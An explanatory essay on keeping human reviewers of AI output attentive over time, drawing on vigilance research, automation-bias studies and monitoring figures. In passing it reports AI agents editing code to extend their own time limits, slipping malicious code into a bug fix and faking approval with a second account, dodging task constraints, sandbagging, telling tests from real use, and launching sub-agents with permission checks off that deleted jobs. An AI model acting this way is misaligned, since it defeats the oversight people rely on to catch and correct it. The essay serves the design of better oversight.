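# Incentive design for people who check AI work over long periods

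## What reviewers of AI work do and how they fail

Human reviewers check what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and step in when it is wrong. Companies pay them to approve the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks with some independence), read AI-written code and reports, grade models' answers, and look for dangerous behaviour. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and measures its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

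By that measure, a reviewer who approves everything contributes nothing. The temptation to do so is strong because the work is repetitive, most items are fine, and the person paying for it can rarely tell whether anyone looked. Incentive design for reviewers means trying to arrange workload, pay, testing and protection so that people keep checking the work and reporting what they find for months.

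### The kinds of review

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it shows the user each command or file change and waits for approval before proceeding. Most requests are routine, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an exception. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. A reviewer has to notice that difference in a line of text, usually while doing other work.

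Software has taken over much of this job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August, a classifier model would decide which actions to allow or block for most subscribers, in place of the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Human approvers will therefore probably see fewer but harder prompts.

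Other reviewers see only the finished product. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work overnight and engineers find completed code changes to review in the morning. The engineers have the advantage of seeing the whole change at once, but a result can look right even when the agent reached it the wrong way. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give the example of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research agent. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results would have had no reason to suspect the attempt.

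Grading is the kind of review done on the most industrial scale. Contractors converse with a model or rate its answers, and developers train later models on the ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 2,660 each. A careless grade does no visible damage on the day, but the next model learns from it.

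When there are too many transcripts for people to read, another AI model, called a monitor, goes through them and flags the suspicious ones. Transcripts are step-by-step records of what an agent or a user did. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 described this process for the company's own use of Claude Code. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, a second model discarded common false positives, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, the number of full transcripts read was about 50 a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's next report.

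The contractor platforms needed a similar retrospective search because their filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months. A model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 that came from neither, plus 30 of the 378 attributed to testing. In all such work, careful reading can catch problems only in the material that reaches the reviewer. The August commentary notes that Anthropic's monitors sampled 0.2% of one class of internal traffic, and that the cybersecurity incidents behind the company's raised risk rating all happened in that class.

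Testers, unlike the other reviewers, check the model itself. They set it tasks and study what it does. Trying to make it behave badly is called red teaming. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. One agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, submitted it to an open-source project, and used a second account to fake an approval.

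Reviewers have to read transcripts to find such behaviour. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, combined human labelling with keyword searches and checks of unusual scores. It found 103 transcripts in which models had, unprompted, tried to get round the constraints of a task, and 32 in which they had given up with ample resources left. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a clean transcript is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

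### Error rate, detection rate and hidden effort

The same few quantities describe all of these jobs. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. A false alarm is a correct output that a reviewer flags as wrong.

In a coding study for Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, and the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own projects at risk, so engineers guarding their own systems may well do better. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a person approving an AI's actions will catch most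 of what matters.

Catching more dangerous actions usually means flagging more harmless ones too. Anthropic's engineers tuned the first stage of their classifier to err towards blocking, and it stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in real traffic. Adding a slower second stage cut that to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that slipped through rose from 6.6% to 17%, on a small set of 52 real cases. A human reviewer faces the same tradeoff when deciding how suspicious an item must look before holding up a colleague's work.

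The detection rate depends on hidden effort, which is the care a reviewer takes that the employer cannot observe directly. The employer here is whoever designs the reviewer's job and pay (economists say "the principal"). The log shows "approved" whether the reviewer read the item carefully or clicked by reflex. Time stamps help a little because they expose approvals that were too fast for a real reading, such as a long code change approved in four seconds, but a reviewer who knows about them can leave the item open and look at something else.

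### The example team

Arithmetic for a hypothetical team of ten reviewers shows how little an approval reveals. Each reviewer handles 100 items a day, 20 days a month, which makes 2,000 items a month per reviewer and 20,000 for the team. A careful check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors, while approving an item without checking it takes no time and catches none. Skipping a check is worth $3 to the reviewer in time and tedium saved, separate from the wage. The AI is wrong on 1 item in 100 at first, and on 1 in 1,000 after it improves.

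| Per month | AI wrong on 1 in 100 | AI wrong on 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each reviewer meets | 20 | 2 |
| Caught by a careful reviewer | 16 | 1.6 |
| Missed by a careful reviewer | 4 | 0.4 |
| Missed by a reviewer who only clicks | 20 | 2 |
| Missed by a careful team of ten | 40 | 4 |
| Missed by a team that only clicks | 200 | 20 |

At four minutes an item, careful checking takes 400 minutes a day, and a reviewer who stops doing it saves effort worth $300 a day, or $6,000 a month. Some reviewers get far less time per item. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had given to 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

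When the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, an employer can tell a careful reviewer from a clicker, who approves everything without checking. Out of 2,000 items in a month, a careful reviewer who raises no false alarms approves about 1,984 and is practically certain to catch at least one error, while a clicker approves all 2,000. When the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000, the careful reviewer approves about 1,998, and about one careful reviewer in five will catch nothing all month by chance (the probability is 0.9992 to the power 2,000, or 20%). On a team of ten careful reviewers, two would typically end the month with the same record as a clicker.

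An employer can't tell a careful reviewer from an idle one just by counting flags. Suppose the careful reviewer wrongly flags 0.4% of correct items, the rate of Anthropic's two-stage classifier. That reviewer would raise eight false alarms a month and catch one or two real errors. An idle colleague could flag ten items at random and look just as busy, unless someone checked which flags were right.

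Counting the errors that escape review can mislead even more. The careful team lets 40 errors through each month while the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100. If the AI's error rate then falls to 1 in 1,000 and every reviewer stops reading, 20 errors get through each month. The employer may take this drop as a sign that review is working better than ever.

Errors that reviewers miss are also slow to surface, and some are noticed only after they cause damage. According to the August commentary, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered those agents, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

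### Four causes of a missed error

Four reviewers could each meet 20 errors in a month and report eight, all for different reasons. The first checks carefully all morning and is too tired to concentrate after lunch. The second is alert all day but clicks through every second item because doing so has no consequences for them. The third reads every item attentively but knows enough to recognise only 40% of the errors. The fourth spots sixteen and reports only half of them. The employer sees eight reports from each, and no single remedy would help all four.

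These causes roughly match four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed and Faas and colleagues adopt: self-control, fitting intentions, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, and the power to act on it.

If reviewers miss problems because they are tired, their detection rate should drop as a session goes on and recover after a break. In Anthropic's experiment, the rate dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the testers may equally have learned from fifty harmless prompts to expect another. The difference matters for scheduling shifts, because a night's sleep restores attention but may not change what reviewers expect.

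A reviewer with no incentive to try is being sensible when they skip a check. Each check takes $3 worth of effort, the error is probably absent, and if it is present, somebody else will bear the loss. Anthropic found that its own employees' review of agent commands seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It attributed this to low caution, because almost no review turns up anything malicious. Breaks will not change the reviewer's incentives, but pay or a real chance that somebody notices a skipped check might.

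From outside, a lack of skill looks much like a lack of effort, but more effort usually does little to fix it. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government that credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law, with a book that does not exist. Fortune (2025) reported that an outside researcher named Rudge caught the error on reading the passage, because the book was unfamiliar and its title seemed preposterous for someone in Crawford's field. A diligent reader without that knowledge could have reread the passage many times and still approved it. The remedy is to assign a reviewer who has the relevant knowledge, or to use a procedure that doesn't require it, such as looking up titles in a library catalogue. Gaube and colleagues also list the detectability of errors separately from the reviewer's capability. Some errors leave too little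 trace for any reviewer to find, and then the employer has to change what the reviewer gets to see.

Some reviewers find an error but don't report it, perhaps because a manager wants the release out this week or because earlier reports led nowhere. Passi and Singh describe users who are formally responsible for an agent's work but lack the time, authority or resources to stop it, and who are blamed when it fails. Training people in this position to spot more errors would only increase the number they leave unreported. Errors can also go unreported for technical reasons. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that switched off the biological filters also switched off the logging of anything they would have flagged, so no warning could reach a reviewer. An employer who wants to know whether errors are going unreported has to trace a few flags from the person or program that raised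 them to someone with the power to act.

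## How attention falls during a shift and when errors are rare

People detect fewer rare targets the longer they monitor for them, a decline psychologists now call the vigilance decrement. Research on it began with radar during the Second World War. British aircrews hunting German submarines in the Bay of Biscay watched a screen for small blips, and they missed more blips as a flight went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, notes that these crews had extensive training and every reason to care. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force, and he measured the decline.

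### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank white dial one step per second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to report the jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 jumps in 20 minutes, or about 1 step in 100, the same as the example team's starting error rate.

On a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the watch. Later experiments with many other tasks mostly found that detection stops falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of the drop comes in the first 15. If that holds for reviewers, someone who gets a break every two hours spends most of the day at the lower level of detection.

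The size of the loss depends on what people are watching. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 experiments with simple visual signals. For signals that stayed still, the loss was small and essentially complete after 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. A page of code doesn't move, so Mackworth's results with a moving pointer may overstate the loss for someone reading code.

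Mackworth also found that a half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Some participants had to listen for a telephone message while they watched, which made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute this improvement to the interruption, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's work. Another group watched a second board on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone, and were warned to expect more signals there. They did no better, which suggests that employers may not be able to keep reviewers alert by telling them how much is at stake.

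In a 1952 version of the test with several nights of lost sleep, one participant, Brian Shackel, had a score that never dropped. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* explains that Shackel had stopped watching. He paced the room counting clicks, compared his count with the pointer's position, and pressed the button if the pointer was a step ahead, usually within the 15 seconds the test allowed. His score reflected this counting method, not the attention the experimenters thought they were measuring. Because the method worked better than watching, an employer who can replace watching with an occasional reconciliation of totals should probably do so.

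### Three ways to catch fewer errors

Suppose a reviewer on the example team catches 80% of errors in the morning and 60% in the afternoon. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers adopted in the early 1960s, is one way to investigate what changed.

The theory assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong items look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags everything above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them, and a higher c means more reluctance to flag. (Many papers use a related measure, β, for the same purpose.) Both come from two observable rates:

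d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and the spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV computes it. With a detection rate of 80% and false alarms on 0.4% of correct items, the z values are 0.84 and −2.65, which give a d′ of 3.49 and a c of 0.91.

The afternoon's 60% could come about in at least three ways. False alarms are counted here for 2,000 items, of which 20 are wrong.

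| | Errors caught | Correct items flagged | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 80% | 0.4% | 8 | 3.49 | 0.91 |
| Afternoon: duller perception | 60% | 2.0% | 39 | 2.32 | 0.91 |
| Afternoon: more reluctance to flag | 60% | 0.06% | 1 | 3.49 | 1.49 |
| Afternoon: a quarter of items unread | 60% | 0.3% | 6 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

A reviewer who gets worse at telling good items from bad ones catches fewer errors and raises more false alarms. A reviewer who becomes reluctant to flag items sees errors as clearly as before but wants more proof, so they catch fewer errors and also raise fewer false alarms. A reviewer who skips a quarter of the items catches a quarter fewer errors and raises a quarter fewer false alarms.

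In that last case, the formulas show a drop in sensitivity and a stricter criterion, even though neither has changed for the items the reviewer reads. Klein and Feltmate make this point about the research literature, and it applies equally to an employer's dashboard. A difference between eight false alarms and six is well within chance, so the employer could not tell that the false-alarm rate had changed.

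### The dispute over which it is

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people report fewer signals as a watch goes on. That year, two of the first papers to apply signal detection theory to the question reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals but stayed about as sensitive to them, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Jerison and Pickett suggested the same year that observers were deciding, moment by moment, whether to look at all.

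In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items, fell over time in most conditions, including many slow tasks and tasks with nothing to remember. This contradicted Parasuraman's 1979 conclusion that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

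Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of the measured fall in sensitivity was an artefact. Participants in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms from the start, so growing reluctance to flag things can't reduce that number much further. It shows up only as fewer catches, which the formula counts as lost sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures and, for one group, included occasional lures naming creatures without four legs. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they analysed all the words. When they compared only the targets with the lures, which drew enough false alarms to measure, the fall disappeared but people still became more reluctant to flag words.

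Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature and that rejecting sensitivity losses entirely is unjustified. Newer studies avoid the artefact by varying signal strength and fitting a curve to the responses. This separates poor perception from lapses, in which a person misses even an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, more reluctance to report signals and more lapses. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), later studies using the same method found that only the changes in reluctance and lapses were robust. A 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues, cited in *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), also found no change in sensitivity.

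The evidence now suggests that people miss more errors late in a shift, or when errors are rare, mainly because they look less and flag less. Duller perception seems to be a smaller or more occasional cause. The distinction matters to employers because the causes have different remedies.

If perception is the problem, the errors have to be easier to see. Showing the old version of a file beside the new one, for instance, saves checkers from having to remember it. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, found that people who could tell the targets apart 90% of the time in a separate test showed no decline in performance during a watch, while those who could do so 75% of the time declined sharply.

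A clearer display helps much less when a reviewer already sees the error but doesn't think it worth reporting. Klein and Feltmate describe one likely reason for this reluctance. People begin a session expecting more targets than there are, and they report less often as they learn the true rate. When Reece made targets more frequent as the session went on, the decline shrank. An employer can also avoid scolding reviewers for false alarms, but none of these measures helps with an item that nobody read.

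### Why people stop looking

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) groups explanations for the decrement in attention into three broad families.

According to depletion theories, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. If so, performance should fall fastest when items come quickly. Rest should restore it, but feedback or a reward late in the shift should do little, because the reviewer has already used up the resource.

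Boredom theories, by contrast, attribute the decline in attention to work that demands too little. Arousal falls and the mind wanders, so the decline should be worst when items come slowly. In these theories, a break helps because it interrupts the monotony, and a change of task or a phone call might work equally well. Feedback should also help by giving the reviewer something to be interested in. A reward should help only to the extent that it keeps the reviewer engaged.

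The opportunity-cost account holds that people direct their attention to whatever seems most worthwhile. A reviewer who has found no errors for an hour reasonably concludes that thinking about something else is a better use of the time. On this account, reward should restore attention at once, even at the end of a long shift, and feedback should help if it persuades the reviewer that checking is worthwhile. Rest should help less if checking seems just as unrewarding afterward. This family of accounts also predicts that a reviewer with two tasks will do worse on one while performance on the other holds steady or improves.

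Simple depletion doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since the participants recovered without rest. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe recent experiments that also suggest a role for motivation, in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the fall in performance. But motivation alone doesn't explain everything. Rann and Almor had 123 people steer a simulated car while responding to targets for about 12 minutes, and the timing of the decline varied with the measure and the pace of the targets. They concluded that each of the three families explained part of the pattern.

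An employer can schedule breaks before psychologists agree on a theory, because rest has some value under all of them. Which theory is right matters more when the employer is considering replacing rest with something else, such as a bonus.

### When errors are rare

Rarity separately makes people more likely to miss targets, even when they can look at each item for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

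A target can also be rare relative to other targets. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in a broader category at the same time. When category targets were rare and specific targets were common, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific ones. Category targets were harder to find anyway, but when both kinds were equally common, the miss rates were closer, at 23% and 9%. A code reviewer who finds a missing test every day and a security hole twice a year is in much the same position, and the frequent small catches may make the reviewer look better at catching serious errors than they are.

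Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list three mechanisms that could produce these misses in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People may give up the search sooner, demand more evidence before calling something a target, or stop directing their eyes towards the features a target would have. Making people wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Video-recording them improved detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Adding extra targets with known answers did help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, which tested rarity against reward, rarity had the stronger effect.

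Mind wandering may link the rarity of errors to the fall in attention during a shift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare.

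Mind wandering is unlikely to explain the whole effect. People whose minds wandered took longer to decide that no target was there, whereas people in the low-prevalence group decided faster on average, so some of them were probably just hurrying. The slower decisions also suggest that time stamps can mislead, since a reviewer who spends six minutes on an item may have been daydreaming for four of them.

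Experience doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, which also appears in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though those figures partly reflect how hard the targets were to see. Screening mammograms in North America find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Once the example team's AI is wrong on only 1 item in 1,000, its errors are rarer than those cancers.

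The first calculations for the team were based on the assumption that a careful reviewer still catches 80% of errors after the AI improves. The next table shows a month of work by all ten reviewers without that assumption, at four minutes an item and with the AI wrong on 1 item in 1,000.

| | Miss rate stays at 20% | Miss rate doubles to 40% | Miss rate quadruples to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
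| Errors missed | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Hours of checking per error caught | 83 | 111 | 333 |
| Chance that a given reviewer catches nothing all month | 20% | 30% | 67% |

The right-hand column is too uncertain to use as a forecast. Wolfe's volunteers went from one target in two bags to one in a hundred, while the team goes from 1 error in 100 items to 1 in 1,000, and the multiplier for that step could be quite different. But it is clear enough that the reviewers contribute much less after the AI improves, although fewer errors get through than before, even in the worst column. When the AI was wrong on 1 item in 100, they needed about eight hours of checking per catch. In the worst column, two out of three reviewers who are honestly trying catch no errors in a month.

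### How far this carries over to reading code

Mackworth's participants had only a moment to notice a signal before it vanished, whereas a code change stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay visible. If that is right, the clock experiments provide little evidence about a person reading a report at their own pace. The low-prevalence experiments are a closer match because their images also stay up until the searcher answers.

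The effect of task complexity is also unclear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Yet Jerison found that watching three displays instead of one made the decline begin almost immediately. Code review is complex, but it is hard to say which of these tasks it resembles.

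Most vigilance experiments used people who had barely done the task before, a weakness Teichner criticized in 1972. In Reece's experiment, participants' performance declined during each of the first three daily sessions but held steady during the fourth and fifth. Professional reviewers have far more practice than that. But unlike a volunteer searching for the letter T, they rarely know what they are looking for, because an AI system can be wrong in ways they have never seen.

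Approving an agent's actions one prompt at a time is the job most like the laboratory tasks, with short, similar items and a yes-or-no answer. It also has the most direct evidence, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. For people who read long code changes or reports, the tendency to miss more errors when they are rare seems more likely to apply than the half-hour decline in attention.

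An employer could measure the decline directly, but only while errors are fairly common. If the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, the example team receives about 100 errors each month before lunch and 100 after. If someone later identified every error the team had missed, a drop from 80 errors caught before lunch to 60 after would be very unlikely to be chance. If the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000, the same drop would be from eight to six, which could easily be chance.

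## How reviewers come to rely on a dependable system over months

A break or a night's sleep can undo much of the vigilance decrement, but a reviewer who has worked with a dependable AI for six months comes back from the weekend still expecting its output to be fine. Checking less is often a sensible response to a system that is rarely wrong, but it is hard to tell when it has stopped being sensible.

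### Reasonable trust, complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risks warrant because it has usually been right. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A code reviewer who approves an agent's change without opening it is complacent. A reviewer who opens it, notices something odd, and approves it anyway because an automated checker passed it shows automation bias. Telling the second reviewer to read more carefully would achieve little, because they had already noticed something odd.

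Automation bias affects people with relevant training. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger.

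Reduced checking is reasonable when a check costs more than it can be expected to save. A check is worth making if

error rate × detection rate × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

For the example team, counting only the $3 of effort, a check is worthwhile at an error rate of 1 in 100 if a missed error costs more than $375. Once the AI is wrong on only 1 item in 1,000, the threshold is $3,750, or $5,000 if reviewers also catch only 60% of errors because errors have become rare. At that point, a reviewer could reasonably stop checking the wording of internal notes, but probably not commands that can delete customers' data.

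A reviewer who follows this rule can still go wrong by misjudging the AI's error rate. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who divide limited effort among projects. Workers who judge the AI's capability accurately put less effort into each project as the AI improves, and total output rises. But if they overestimate its capability, they cut their effort too far, and a better AI can make the whole system perform worse.

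A reviewer has to read many items carefully to justify a low estimate of the AI's error rate. Suppose a missed error costs $1,000, so that checking stops being worthwhile when the AI is wrong on fewer than about 1 item in 270. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would have to read about 1,000 items without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. That is ten days of work, and items approved without reading don't count towards the 1,000. An update to the model or a new kind of task makes the old evidence much less useful.

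An employer can ask a reviewer who is checking less where their estimate of the error rate comes from, and how they would find out if it doubled. The reviewer can't answer either question by pointing to months without problems unless somebody was checking for errors during that time.

People can also trust a system too little. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

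### Why checking doesn't recover by itself

Suppose a reviewer reads all 2,000 items in the first month and finds 16 errors. That seems few enough to justify reading only half the items in the second month, when the reviewer finds eight errors. A reviewer who assumes the unread items were correct will conclude that the AI now makes half as many errors, and will read even less. The table covers four months of this reviewer's work, including an update in the fourth month that triples the AI's error rate.

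| Month | AI's error rate | Share of items read | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate as it appears to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 16 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% | 8 | 12 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1% | 25% | 4 | 16 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 3% | 10% | 5 | 55 | 0.2% |

By the fourth month the AI's error rate is three times what it was at the start, but the reviewer is finding less than a third as many errors. The reviewer sees no reason to start reading again unless one of the 55 missed errors causes visible damage. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a model by de Véricourt and Gürkan in which this "verification bias" can keep supervisors from learning whether the machine's judgement is better than their own.

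The reviewer could have avoided the trap by comparing error rates, without reading everything. Five errors in the 200 items read in month four is a rate of about 2.5%, three times the rate in month one. This works only if the 200 items are a random sample, because items that look suspicious are not typical of the rest. Five errors could also be bad luck for one reviewer, but ten reviewers who pooled their counts would find about 48 errors where they expected 16, which is very unlikely to be chance.

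Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggest that real users of AI behave in much the same way. One person said they checked the system's work at first, then left the work to it once it was "doing a good job". Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist, though it was unclear whether such renewed care lasts.

The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified faulty code when it failed the automatic checks. When faulty code passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran generic tests that revealed nothing about the fault, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. If this is typical, a visible failure leads reviewers to resume checking only for the kind of error that automatic checks already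 catch.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

The car drove itself, and the operator behind the wheel had to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. Uber had originally put two people in each car, and the second recorded notable events for the engineers. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew to one operator, who had to do both jobs.

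The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator looked at a phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked back at the road about a second before the crash. The board considered this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash can't show how much of the distraction came from complacency and how much from boredom, and the two probably reinforce each other.

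Uber prohibited operators from using phones and recorded them with a camera inside the car. The board found that managers could have used such recordings to check on operators but rarely did, and that removing the second operator made this weak supervision worse. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision and inadequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

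The managers were in much the same position as the reviewer in the table. Shifts ended without a crash whether or not the operator had been watching, so the managers could learn little about the operators from the lack of crashes. With two people in the car, each could at least see what the other was doing. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and added a system that monitored operators' attention as they drove.

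### Whether experts notice that a tool has got worse

The reviewer in the table misses the change because they read so little. A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 suggests that experts can miss a severe decline even when they give an answer on every case. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

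A physician who always copied the AI would have been right 90% of the time at the start and never at the end. The group therefore did worse than the AI while it was accurate, and must have rejected its answer more than half the time in the last stage. They were evidently judging individual cases themselves without concluding that the tool had failed.

That may explain an apparent conflict with *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in which 93% of warned participants and 81.6% of unwarned ones said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's results. Noticing that a system makes errors is easier than noticing that it has started making more, and a reviewer has to notice the increase to know when to check more.

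The heart-sound trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so the result is not reassuring for reviewers whose AI slowly gets worse.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A proposed answer influences people even when they have the information they need to reject it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the correct grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The grades they gave were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the correct grade on average,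 compared with 3 points if they had accepted the proposal.

The researchers told some teachers that a proposed grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the proposed grade was too harsh, the grades of teachers told it came from an AI were 22% further from the correct grade than those of teachers told it came from a colleague, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The gap in the raw averages was about 14%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the stated source made no detectable difference. Most of the teachers' error therefore seems to have come from seeing a proposed grade at all, although the experiment had no group without one. Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment measured first reactions rather than reliance over months.

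One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, and earlier evidence supported it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs in which people had to decide first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

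In the heart-sound trial, physicians did no better when they formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians, the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is a good reason not to treat judging first as a dependable safeguard.

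A person who answers first still has to decide which answer to believe when the AI disagrees, and may defer to the AI if the case is hard. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. But the experts had made those earlier estimates two weeks before, so they may not have remembered them.

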